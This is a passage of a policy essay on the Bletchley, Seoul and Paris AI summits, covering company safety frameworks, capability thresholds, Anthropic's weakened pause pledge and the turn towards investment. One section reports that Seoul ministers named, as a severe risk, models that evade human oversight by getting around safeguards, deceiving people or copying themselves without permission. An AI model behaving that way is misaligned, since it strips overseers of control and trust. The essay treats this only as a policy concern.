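Later events have strengthened the case against relying on the companies' promises. Anthropic eventually weakened the policy Amodei had described at Bletchley, as AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* records. In July 2026, almost three years after saying he wanted to get ahead of the danger, Hassabis was still trying to set up a standards body. He proposed one led by the United States and modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, and hoped to have it running by the end of the year, according to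 Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

### Extinction as advertising

A company that warns its technology could end humanity is also telling people how powerful that technology is. In *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), Peta Masters of King's College London worried that the leading developers had an interest in overclaiming and in trying to "mystify non-specialists".

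In his conversation with Sunak, Musk made a forecast that could serve as both a warning and a sales pitch. He predicted AI "smarter than the smartest human" and warned that it might be like a magic genie, since stories about wishes usually end badly. He also promised that it would bring a "universal high income" and a time when "no job is needed". An investor and a prime minister could therefore draw very different conclusions from the same forecast.

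Better evidence for the charge would be company documents that describe the warnings as marketing, investors who said the warnings had persuaded them, or a rise in funding that new products could not explain. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the increase in hype or investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks. Companies also seldom publish their marketing motives, so the lack of evidence does not show that the charge is false.

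Warnings might also put customers off, even if they impressed investors. At a reception at Google DeepMind's headquarters on the eve of the summit, Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, said that if "we actually terrify people too much", the health service and transport network would not adopt AI. She called missing out on the benefits the biggest risk of all.

### How far the executives agreed on timing

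Amodei, Suleyman and Musk gave similar figures for growth. Amodei told the summit that the computing power available for AI was growing eightfold each year, and that this growth was unlikely to slow in the next few years. Suleyman expected models 1,000 times larger within three or four years, which is roughly what eightfold annual growth would produce. Musk told Sunak that AI was growing "by perhaps five or tenfold per year", but he was referring to capability, which has no agreed unit, rather than computing power.

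They agreed much less about when the dangers would arrive. In July Amodei had given senators a timeline of two to three years for biological misuse. In his prepared remarks at Bletchley he said only that several threats would probably become very serious "at some unknown point in the near future". The vaguer forecast may not mean he had changed his mind, since the tests he proposed did not depend on a date.

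Hassabis placed the risk from AGI in the "longer-term" and gave no year. Musk thought AI might be the most pressing existential risk because of the "timescale and rate of advancement", but he gave a firm figure only for the next year. Suleyman's five years referred to when the industry would have to consider a pause, not to when a catastrophe would happen. Deschamps reports in *Cohere co-founder 'skeptical' of AI creating sci-fi doomsday scenarios* that Gomez has said AI is not bound to exceed human abilities any time soon. Clegg's only deadline was the 2024 elections.

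Yoshua Bengio, who did not run an AI company, gave one of the shortest timelines for danger, telling DW that the models due in 2024 "could be very dangerous". Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative, also emphasised 2024. He told reporters that the summit was "focused on next year's models" and not on long-term risk. Many observers disagreed, and CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* describes both the summit and the Musk interview as having pushed long-term risks to the forefront.

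Sunak told the ITV programme *Peston* that nobody could be certain about the risk of extinction and that many experts thought it was "not remotely going to happen". He argued that a danger comparable to a pandemic or nuclear war justified protective steps "even if it's a small possibility". That argument did not depend on when AI would become dangerous, but ministers would have needed to know this to plan beyond the models due in 2024, and the executives did not agree on an answer.

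## Seoul: commitments tied to capabilities instead of dates

At Bletchley, company leaders could not give ministers an agreed date for when AI would become dangerous. In Seoul six months later, companies and governments planned without one. Sixteen companies promised to decide in advance how much risk from a model would be too much, and to stop if a model reached that point and they could not make it safer. They did not have to predict when a model would reach it.

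### How a threshold works

A company using this method first sets a risk threshold, which describes an ability that would make a model much more dangerous, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. The company then tests its models for that ability. If a model has it, the company must add safeguards it chose beforehand. If the safeguards are not ready, it must hold the model back or stop training.

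The first policy of this kind was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which Amodei described at Bletchley. Anthropic (2026) later called such promises "if-then" commitments. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with Level 2 for less capable models. If a model could help someone create dangerous weapons, the company would have to move to Level 3, which required stricter protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as writing that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind.

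A later version of the policy described the threshold more precisely, as the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. The wording appears in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

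Anthropic first used the Level 3 safeguards in May 2025. They include classifiers, programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous material. Anthropic found it hard to tell when a model had crossed the threshold. Once its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. In doubtful cases, Anthropic added the safeguards as a precaution.

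People who disagree about timelines can still agree on a threshold. Suppose one executive expects models to be able to help amateurs make biological weapons in 2025 and another expects it in 2050. Both can promise to apply safeguards once models have that ability. The safeguards would take effect in 2025 if the first executive is right, while the promise would place almost no burden on the signatories until 2050 if the second is right.

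Commitments tied to capabilities are easy for sceptics to sign, which is also a weakness. A company that signs because the danger seems remote has not shown what it will do when the danger is close and stopping would be expensive.

Companies also still need forecasts to keep the promise. Suppose a company tests its models every six months and needs nine months to build the safeguards. A model in training could cross the threshold soon after one test, and nobody would notice for almost six months. Even with perfect tests, the company would need to estimate what its models will be able to do nine months ahead, so that it could start on the safeguards in time. If progress is slow, it can start when a model is fairly close to the threshold, but if progress is fast, it has to start much earlier or be willing to stop and wait.

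Anthropic has run into both problems. It supported a long laboratory trial to learn how much its models could help with biological work, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. It also cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the strictest level of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible". Even with more warning, a company probably could not reach that level without government help.

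### What the companies promised

The UK and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. Nine of the signatories were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Inflection AI and IBM. The others were Cohere from Canada; Mistral AI from France; G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates; Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea; and Zhipu AI from China. AGORA's copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs, most of which leave an important decision to the company.

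| Paragraph | What the company promised | What it could decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| I | To assess risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training | How far to use outside testers' results |
| II | To set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards, and to monitor how close its models are | Where the thresholds lie and how to measure them |
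| III | To explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds | Which safeguards to use |
| IV | To say what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy the model | Whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue |
| V | To keep improving its tests, thresholds and safeguards | How much to spend |
| VI | To assign people and resources to keeping these promises | How to organise the work |
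| VII | To report publicly on what it has done and share more detail with trusted bodies, such as its home government | What is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish |
| VIII | To explain how outsiders help assess its risks and its compliance | Whether outsiders take part at all |

Paragraph II does not define "severe" or "intolerable". Companies had to explain how they chose their thresholds and give specific examples of situations they would not accept. They also agreed to take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". A company could base a threshold on a capability, an estimate of risk, its safeguards or how people would use the model, as long as it was possible to check whether the model had crossed that threshold.

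Paragraph IV contains the strongest promise, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risks below the thresholds. It makes no exception for a company whose rivals continue to develop or deploy such systems.

The introduction to the Commitments considerably weakens the promise to stop, because it allows a company's approach to all eight paragraphs to "evolve" as long as the company explains the change publicly. A company could therefore soften that promise, publish its reasons and still argue that it was keeping the Commitments.

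The only deadline required each company to publish a safety framework, a document setting out its thresholds and safeguards, by the Paris summit less than nine months later. The companies appointed no one to check the frameworks and set no penalty for failing to publish one.

### Where the promises came from

The Commitments drew mainly on promises that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made to the White House on 21 July 2023, and on a code of conduct that the G7 countries had developed. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* names both as precursors. All seven companies also signed the Commitments in Seoul. Besides the eight paragraphs, the signatories endorsed a list of good practices, such as hiring people to attack their own models, protecting model weights from thieves and helping users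 recognise AI-generated images and sound. This list closely follows the White House promises, which Slaughter and May's *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* describes.

The thresholds came from company policies, but METR, a nonprofit, says it introduced the idea in 2023, before Anthropic turned it into a working policy that September. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework later that year, and Google DeepMind adopted a broadly similar policy. In Seoul, the governments persuaded more than a dozen other companies to promise to do the same.

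This is one of the clearest cases of company influence on a summit text. A distinctive mechanism appeared first in Anthropic's policy, Amodei recommended it to ministers at Bletchley, and six months later two governments announced it as an international commitment. Anthropic says it wrote the policy because new dangers "could emerge rapidly" from an "exponentially advancing technology", so an expectation of fast progress was behind the idea. But the commitment did not include Amodei's forecast, so Zhipu or IBM could sign without sharing that expectation.

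The Commitments also suited the companies that already had frameworks. They had little new to write, while their competitors had to start from nothing.

### What the governments agreed

On 22 May, ministers from 27 countries and the EU's representative took the same approach at the AI Seoul Summit. Their *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) described two abilities that could make a model a severe risk. One was giving meaningful help to "non-state actors", such as terrorists, seeking chemical or biological weapons. The other was evading human oversight, for example by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission.

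The Seoul ministers' statement was much more specific than the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments referred to "unintended issues of control". For example, a tester can check whether a model can copy itself to another computer. The ministers did not repeat Amodei's estimate of two to three years for biological misuse.

The ministers' thresholds would require less than the companies'. When a model reaches a company's threshold, the company must stop unless it can reduce the risk. The ministers wanted to identify the point at which a risk became severe, but did not say what a government would do when a model reached it. Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, drew the same distinction in the UK government's closing announcement, saying that companies would set thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would work out "where risks become severe".

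British officials presented this as the first agreement to develop shared thresholds. In the statement, ministers only "plan to collaborate" with companies, researchers and civil society on them, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. China did not sign, although a Chinese company had promised to stop at a threshold.

The leaders of ten countries and the EU had been more general the day before. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), they "note" the companies' Commitments, support cooperation between AI safety institutes, and call safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals". President Yoon Suk Yeol also promised a Korean safety institute, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon*.

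The ministers gave six paragraphs of their statement to safety, four to innovation and three to inclusivity. Under innovation, they wanted more AI in public services, manufacturing, logistics and finance, and easier access to AI resources for small businesses and universities. They also encouraged companies to use low-power chips. South Korea is a major chipmaker, and its science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, offered to share what the country had achieved with them. Under inclusivity, ministers promised to support AI education and to help developing countries build and use AI.

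Technology companies signed a separate pledge about economic growth on 22 May. In the *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), held by "The World and Japan" Database, they acknowledge their role in "fostering the AI industry ecosystem" and improving people's lives through AI products. The turn towards opportunity had therefore begun before France took over as host. In Seoul, however, ministers kept the work on severe risks and added opportunity alongside it.

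The language about danger also became calmer. At Bletchley, governments had written of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and called research on the risks "especially urgent". Neither "catastrophic" nor "urgent" appears in the Seoul Declaration or the ministerial statement, though the leaders still referred to AI's "unprecedented advancements" and the ministers to a "pressing need" to consider safety throughout a system's life. Governments may have felt less need to stress the danger once they had started work on testing and thresholds. South Korea's wish to promote its industry is another likely reason. The companies' forecasts do not explain the change, because the companies had not said that the danger was further away.

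### What scientists said about the pace of progress

The ministers also welcomed the interim version of the scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, which dozens of experts had prepared for the summit. The report gave governments an alternative to the companies' forecasts, but it did not predict a date of its own. The experts disagreed about whether AI's abilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly. The pace depended largely on whether companies could keep improving models by making them larger and refining existing methods, or whether researchers would first need new breakthroughs.

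The full report, published in January 2025 as the *International AI Safety Report*, kept this wide range, even for the following months and years. It warned that measures adopted before the evidence was clear might prove unnecessary or ineffective, but that if policymakers waited, a dangerous ability might appear too quickly for them to respond.

Amodei and Hassabis could cite the fast end of that range to support their forecasts, and Yann LeCun could cite the slow end to support his doubts. The disagreement gave governments a reason to prepare for fast progress without assuming it, and setting a capability threshold is one way to do that. The experts' uncertainty therefore justified the Seoul approach better than any company's predicted date did.

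### What executives said in Seoul

The British announcement does not quote Altman, Hassabis, Amodei or Legg, who had made the best-known forecasts of 2023. Most of the large American companies spoke through lawyers and policy chiefs. OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to the ministers' session, and Google DeepMind sent its general counsel, Tom Lue, according to the Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI*.

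None of the executives in the announcement gave a date for AGI or for any dangerous capability. Only Peng Zhang, the chief executive of Zhipu, mentioned AGI. He said it held "the promise of transforming numerous aspects of our lives" and made safety measures imperative.

The others mostly spoke in support of what their companies were already doing. Anna Makanju of OpenAI compared the Commitments to her company's Preparedness Framework and was "particularly glad" that companies could refine their approaches as the science developed. Nick Clegg of Meta promoted the company's new open model, Llama 3, and hoped for more streamlined international initiatives. Aidan Gomez of Cohere was pleased that Britain and the industry had "increasingly focused on the most pressing concerns", which he said included misinformation, data security and bias.

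Gomez had signed a document about severe risks while praising a shift in focus to other risks. He could do both because Cohere would choose its own thresholds. Cohere and Anthropic both signed the Commitments without agreeing on which risks they were guarding against.

Several supporters of the Commitments already saw them as a first step and thought voluntary promises would not be enough. Bengio welcomed the commitment to halt dangerous models but said it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, hoped it would lay the foundation for domestic regulation. The British government collected all these statements for a press release, so they are poor evidence of what anyone said in private about the summit's urgency.

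### Who published a framework

The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors technology companies, found that ten of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment by the Paris deadline of 10 February 2025. It gave six companies an F and Anthropic the highest grade, a B-. Even the better frameworks, such as those of OpenAI and Microsoft, had vague thresholds.

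*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, cites the same assessment and counts six companies that complied in full, four that complied in part and six that fell short. A company counted as complying in full if it covered every item, even if it covered them badly. Based on these figures, about ten companies had probably published some kind of framework by the deadline.

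Few of the others published frameworks later. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI had joined three days before the deadline, bringing the number of signatories to twenty (MLex, 2025). By late 2025, twelve had frameworks, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: ten of the original sixteen, plus Nvidia and Magic. Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu, the Technology Innovation Institute, MiniMax and 01.AI had none. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing rules, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Mistral's failure to publish one was awkward for France, which hosted the Paris summit, because Mistral was the country's best-known AI company.

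Some of the published frameworks left out the main promise. In its December 2025 comparison, METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Only those from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had all three. Cohere's had none, and it dealt with risks such as malicious software, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, which fits what Gomez had said in Seoul.

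The companies that did set limits also defined severe risk very differently, as the evidence in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) shows. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI sets its threshold for catastrophic misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Meta uses written descriptions of catastrophic outcomes. One company could therefore judge a model's risk intolerable while another judged the same model's risk acceptable. The ministers' shared thresholds might have prevented this.

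### How the companies changed their promises

Between 2025 and 2026, AI companies weakened their promises to pause, while covering more risks and publishing more about them. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned these promises. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' actions, and its leaders could overrule its internal safety advisers. The institute's reviewers thought Google DeepMind had effectively cancelled its earlier promise to pause. However, Google DeepMind had extended its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and internal use of models, and Meta had added loss of control to its own.

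Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute campaigns on extreme risks and that several of its seven reviewers are prominent critics of the companies. The reviewers' grades for safety frameworks, which ranged from a B- for Anthropic to an F for DeepSeek and Mistral, are therefore open to dispute. Mistral told Axios that the index penalised open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. The objection may be fair, but it does not excuse Mistral from publishing a framework. The Commitments made no exception for open models, and Meta wrote a framework while it was giving such models away.

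Anthropic has explained its retreat most fully. On 24 February 2026 it replaced its policy with a third version that no longer promised a pause. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company's main argument is that the danger from AI depends on what every developer does. It argues that if it stopped alone, less careful companies would take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

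The Seoul Commitments should have weakened that argument, since Anthropic's main rivals had made the same promise. But nobody could enforce the promises, and Anthropic and several rivals had left themselves room to keep developing their models. Anthropic's original policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, five months after Seoul, Anthropic widened this exception to cover any competitor about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

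Williams and Freund conclude that the promise to pause had always been conditional, and that Anthropic had let people think it was firmer. They also point out that thresholds give a company a reason not to declare that a model has crossed one, because it would then have to pay for expensive safeguards or stop altogether. Anthropic gave this as another reason for the change. Ambiguous results, like those of the biology tests, leave a company a lot of room to decide either way.

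Anthropic's new policy keeps the Level 3 safeguards whatever competitors do. It now only recommends stronger protection, such as security that could stop state-sponsored hackers, for the industry as a whole. Anthropic also removed a threshold for models that could do all the work of a junior AI researcher. A model crosses the remaining threshold for AI research if it can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. A company that waits until then to build safeguards will have much less time to do it.

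In return, Anthropic promised to publish a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months, including some models it uses only internally. It also publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals. Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to view it more favourably, because they preferred an honest account of the company's limits to a promise it would not keep. They still worried that Anthropic would mostly be assessing itself, and that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the added openness.

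As the companies loosened their promises to stop, some governments required them to publish frameworks. California's law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to publish a framework, explain how they define thresholds for catastrophic risk, and follow the framework. New York and the EU have similar requirements, and Illinois has added independent audits. A developer covered by the California law can no longer ignore its own framework as freely as it could ignore the Seoul Commitments, but it still writes the framework and can choose a threshold it does not expect to reach.

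In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. According to the Future of Life Institute, each would do so only if well-funded competitors in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. This adds a condition to the Seoul commitments, under which a company was supposed to stop because of what its own model could do.

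## Paris: how the agenda moved to opportunity and competitiveness

France had already changed the summit's name by the time leaders met in Seoul. In their declaration of 21 May 2024, they looked forward to "the upcoming AI Action Summit to be held in France", according to the Australian government's copy. Donald Trump was still a presidential candidate, and the Chinese company DeepSeek would not release the capable, low-cost model that alarmed American investors for another eight months. Trump and DeepSeek both later affected the mood in Paris, but neither can explain why "safety" disappeared from the title.

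Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy for AI, explained the shift on a podcast. She said that safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and so stops people from "being on the front foot" (Neuillé, 2025, *From Safety To Action*). She added that, after two summits, the organisers also wanted to show that "you're not just meeting to meet". Bouverot had previously co-chaired France's national AI commission, which worked out how the country could become a leader in the field.

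### Five themes and more than 1,000 guests

The organisers divided the programme into five themes, each with its own envoy. The French government set out its aims for them in its *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*. For public-interest AI, it planned a platform for shared datasets, open-source tools and training, so that countries without a large AI industry could build their own systems. For the future of work, it wanted a network of observatories to track AI's effects on jobs. For innovation and culture, it wanted faster adoption of AI along with respect for copyright and payment for creative work. For global governance, it hoped to coordinate the many overlapping international initiatives on AI.

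Safety came under the remaining theme, trust. More than 20 countries, about 50 civil society organisations and about 30 companies took part in preparing it. The organisers promised work on cybersecurity, malicious use and manipulated information, and a review of companies' voluntary commitments. They did not mention the possibility of people losing control of an AI system, which had been one of Bletchley's two main subjects.

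France also consulted far more widely than Britain had. According to the press kit, the organisers sought the views of 800 companies and civil society organisations, held five meetings for civil society, and received several thousand contributions to a public consultation. As a result, the summit drew a larger and more varied group. The heads of the main AI developers had been among about 150 guests at Bletchley, where the whole event was about their future products. At the Grand Palais in Paris, they were among more than 1,000 people, many of whom had come to talk about copyright, energy or jobs.

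### The opening speech and the safety report

On the first morning, Bouverot told the opening ceremony it was high time to "move from science fiction to the real world of application of AI", according to Xinhua's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025). *5 Notes from the Big Paris A.I. Summit* (2025) reports that she also criticised the "exaggerated fears" of people focused on AI safety.

The sentence in Xinhua's report does not mention extinction, and the French government had used the same contrast in its press kit when it promised to "demystify" AI for the public. But many delegates thought Bouverot was dismissing existential risk, and they were probably right. In an interview before the summit, she had said that there was no evidence yet that AI could escape human control.

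The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley, came out less than two weeks before the Paris summit. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on extreme risks who attended the summit, writes in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, that the organisers "relegated" discussion of the report to a back room. He says other groups hastily arranged presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city. He writes as a disappointed participant, and admits that he and others in his field had misjudged how quickly political priorities were changing. AI for Good's *AI Action Summit Report*, also written by an attendee, similarly calls the safety report "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that "looked to tools not rules". It adds that a former Chinese ambassador to Britain suggested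 "TL:DR" ("too long, didn't read") as a verdict on the safety report's length.

Many AI companies had written the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul, but none presented one at the official event, according to CSIS. They used the stage to show new products instead. Loss of control came up at side events where Yoshua Bengio was a frequent speaker. The final statement signed by governments did not mention his safety report.

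### The investment pledges

On 10 February Macron announced pledges of €109 billion (about $112 billion) for AI in France over the coming years. Reuters' *Details of 110 billion euros in investment pledges at France's AI summit* (2025) lists €20 billion from Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm, and up to €50 billion in financing from the United Arab Emirates. SiliconANGLE (2025) puts the Emirati share at €30 to €50 billion and reports that most of the total would pay for data centres.

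These were investors' plans, not French public spending. Brookfield and the Emirates together accounted for between just under half and almost two-thirds of the total. That is in some tension with the French government's emphasis on "sovereignty and strategic independence", though France can more easily regulate a data centre in France than one in the United States.

Macron compared the sum with Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre project that OpenAI and its partners had announced in the United States in January. He called it "the same ratio". That is about right by population, since France has roughly a fifth as many people as the United States, but France had promised about twice as much relative to the size of its economy. CSIS reports that Macron also turned Trump's slogan about oil drilling into "plug baby, plug" to advertise France's nuclear power in his speech.

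The next day Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, launched InvestAI, a plan to "mobilise" €200 billion of investment. It included a new €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", large computing sites for training the most complex models, according to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025). CSIS reports that more than 60 companies and investors had already pledged €150 billion of this through a private initiative, and the Commission was to add €50 billion. Von der Leyen told the summit that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs".

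### Vance and "AI opportunity"

J. D. Vance, the new American vice president, spoke on 11 February, shortly before von der Leyen. He said that AI safety had been the theme of an earlier summit and that his own subject was "AI opportunity" (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He made four points: the United States would keep its lead in AI and wanted to be other countries' partner of choice; excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off"; American AI had to stay free of ideological bias; and the administration would ensure that AI created jobs.

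Vance spent much of the speech complaining about European law. He objected to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content, and to the EU's data protection rules, which he said cost small companies endless legal fees. He told other governments that America "cannot and will not accept" their "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he later said building power plants and chip factories, not hand-wringing about safety, would win the AI future.

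One of his arguments, now part of American policy, was that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents". Yann LeCun, Meta's chief scientist, had made a similar charge against his competitors Hassabis, Altman and Amodei in 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit.

Vance also rejected the companies' forecasts. He said that AI "will never replace human beings" and that too many of the industry's leaders "really miss the point" when they talk about replacing workers. He gave no evidence for this, and it is hard to reconcile with those leaders' predictions that winter. According to RUSI, Amodei had written that AI systems better than all humans at nearly all cognitive tasks could arrive as early as 2026 and would "almost certainly" do so by 2030. Hassabis gave a 50% chance that AI would reach Einstein-level ability by 2030, and Altman had reportedly told Trump that AGI would arrive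 during his presidency.

### The three texts side by side

The official texts changed as much as the speeches did. The table compares the UK government's published text of the Bletchley Declaration, the Australian copy of the Seoul ministers' statement, and the Paris statement from the Canadian Prime Minister's website.

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
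| Risk named | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from misuse or loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology | "Severe risks" from models that help build chemical or biological weapons or evade human oversight | "The risks of AI to information integrity" |
| Urgency | Understanding the risks is "especially urgent"; "urgency" also applies to rights, bias and privacy | A "pressing need" to consider safety throughout a system's life | "Need and urgency to narrow the inequalities" between countries |
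| Duties of developers | A "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing | A "particular responsibility" for safety; governments to help set thresholds | None; signatories "note the voluntary commitments" from earlier summits |
| Growth | "Inclusive economic growth"; regulation should be "pro-innovation and proportionate" | AI to "revolutionize productivity" in manufacturing, logistics and finance | "Industrial recovery and development"; "opportunity for sustainable growth" |

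The Bletchley Declaration uses "risk" or "risks" 18 times, including once in "risk-based", and the Seoul ministers' statement uses them 22 times. The Paris statement, which is about two-thirds as long as the Bletchley Declaration, uses "risks" once and does not use "frontier" or "catastrophic".

The Paris statement has little about competitiveness in place of the risks it leaves out. "Opportunity" or "opportunities" appears three times in the Bletchley Declaration and only once in the Paris statement. The Paris signatories wrote mainly about digital divides, developing countries, energy, jobs and the United Nations. They also wanted to avoid "market concentration". A footnote in the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists the nine countries that founded the public-interest platform (Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India,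 Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia).

Paris therefore had two new agendas. Macron, von der Leyen and Vance talked about investment and national advantage, while the diplomats had written a text about sharing AI more fairly. Both agendas included little about extreme risks, though for different reasons, and the Trump administration favored only the one about investment and national advantage.

### The American and British refusals

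The American reasons for not signing are less well documented. CSIS reports that the United States disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reports that the stated concern was excessive regulation, but that many people thought the words "inclusive" and "digital divides" had made it impossible for the United States to sign. Vance's speech is consistent with either explanation.

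According to RUSI, the London *Times* reported on the first day that the United States had set three conditions for the text: it could not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. If that is true, France met only the first. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and reaffirmed their commitment to a UN dialogue and scientific panel on AI. Leaving out existential risk would have been a small concession for France, since the word "existential" does not appear in the Bletchley or Seoul texts either.

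Britain's stated reason, given to the *Financial Times* by a spokesperson, was that the statement did not provide "enough practical clarity on global governance" or sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The second complaint fits the text, which mentions neither cybersecurity nor biotechnology, the areas governments had named as special concerns at Bletchley. The first is less convincing, because the declaration Britain wrote in 2023 was hardly clearer about who should govern AI. Meyer suggests that Britain was also falling into line with Trump. Britain could have had both motives, and a government that wanted to stay close to Washington would have been unlikely to say so.

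Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but are missing from the Paris list. Ó hÉigeartaigh counts such countries as having refused, though a government may be missing only because it sent nobody with the authority to sign. China signed, as did Hugging Face, the only individual company on the Élysée's first list of signatories.

### Britain renames its institute

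On 13 February, two days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. It gained a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Meyer reports that on the same day the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using the company's Claude models in public services.

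Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the changes would help "unleash AI and grow the economy". Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, said its focus had been on security from the start. That was only partly true, since the institute had invited grant applications on AI's effects on society, including bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, said the government seemed to be signalling that bias and discrimination were no longer a priority, and that it was unclear whether it still had a plan to address such harms.

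Meyer also thought the institute had stopped looking at the danger of AI escaping human control, but that seems to read too much into the new name. Kyle had said that losing control of advanced AI, "particularly Artificial General Intelligence", would be catastrophic and "must be avoided at all costs", as RUSI quotes him.

France widened the agenda until extreme risks were a small part of it, whereas Britain narrowed its institute's work to roughly the scope it had set for Bletchley in 2023, when it had left bias to other forums. Britain's justification had changed, however. Sunak had presented safety as a response to warnings from the pioneers of AI, while Kyle presented security as a way to pursue growth.

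### Why the agenda changed

French industrial policy explains most of the new direction. Macron had been trying to make France a leader in AI since 2017, and the government had spent about €2.5 billion on its AI strategy, according to the press kit. Several pages of the kit list reasons to invest in France, including more than 1,000 AI start-ups, electricity that was 93 per cent low-carbon in 2023, and a planned law to speed up permits for data centres. The summit's last day included a "Business Day" at Station F, a large start-up campus in Paris.

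France also had a domestic company to protect, Mistral AI, which was worth more than $6 billion by early 2025. During the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy tried to loosen the rules, and supporters of the change argued that the planned version could be "lethal" for Mistral and similar companies, Neuillé writes. France voted for the law only after winning amendments. Having just fought to lighten the rules for Mistral, the French government had little reason to host a summit about restraining AI developers.

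Britain had also wanted investment, but it held a summit on extreme risks, perhaps because Sunak thought safety was the part of AI in which Britain could lead. By 2024 Britain had taken that role and set up a safety institute. France would have gained less from being the second country to claim the role, and it had engineers, nuclear power and Mistral to offer instead.

Company lobbying is another possible explanation, since Mistral also lobbied for softer European rules. That doesn't show that it lobbied over the summit, though, and because Mistral and the government wanted much the same thing, it would be hard to tell who had persuaded whom. The American companies are less likely to have shaped the agenda. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) reports that Sundar Pichai of Google told the summit "the biggest risk could be missing out", but Google would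 hardly have asked governments to promote open models and avoid market concentration, goals that suit Mistral and Hugging Face much better.

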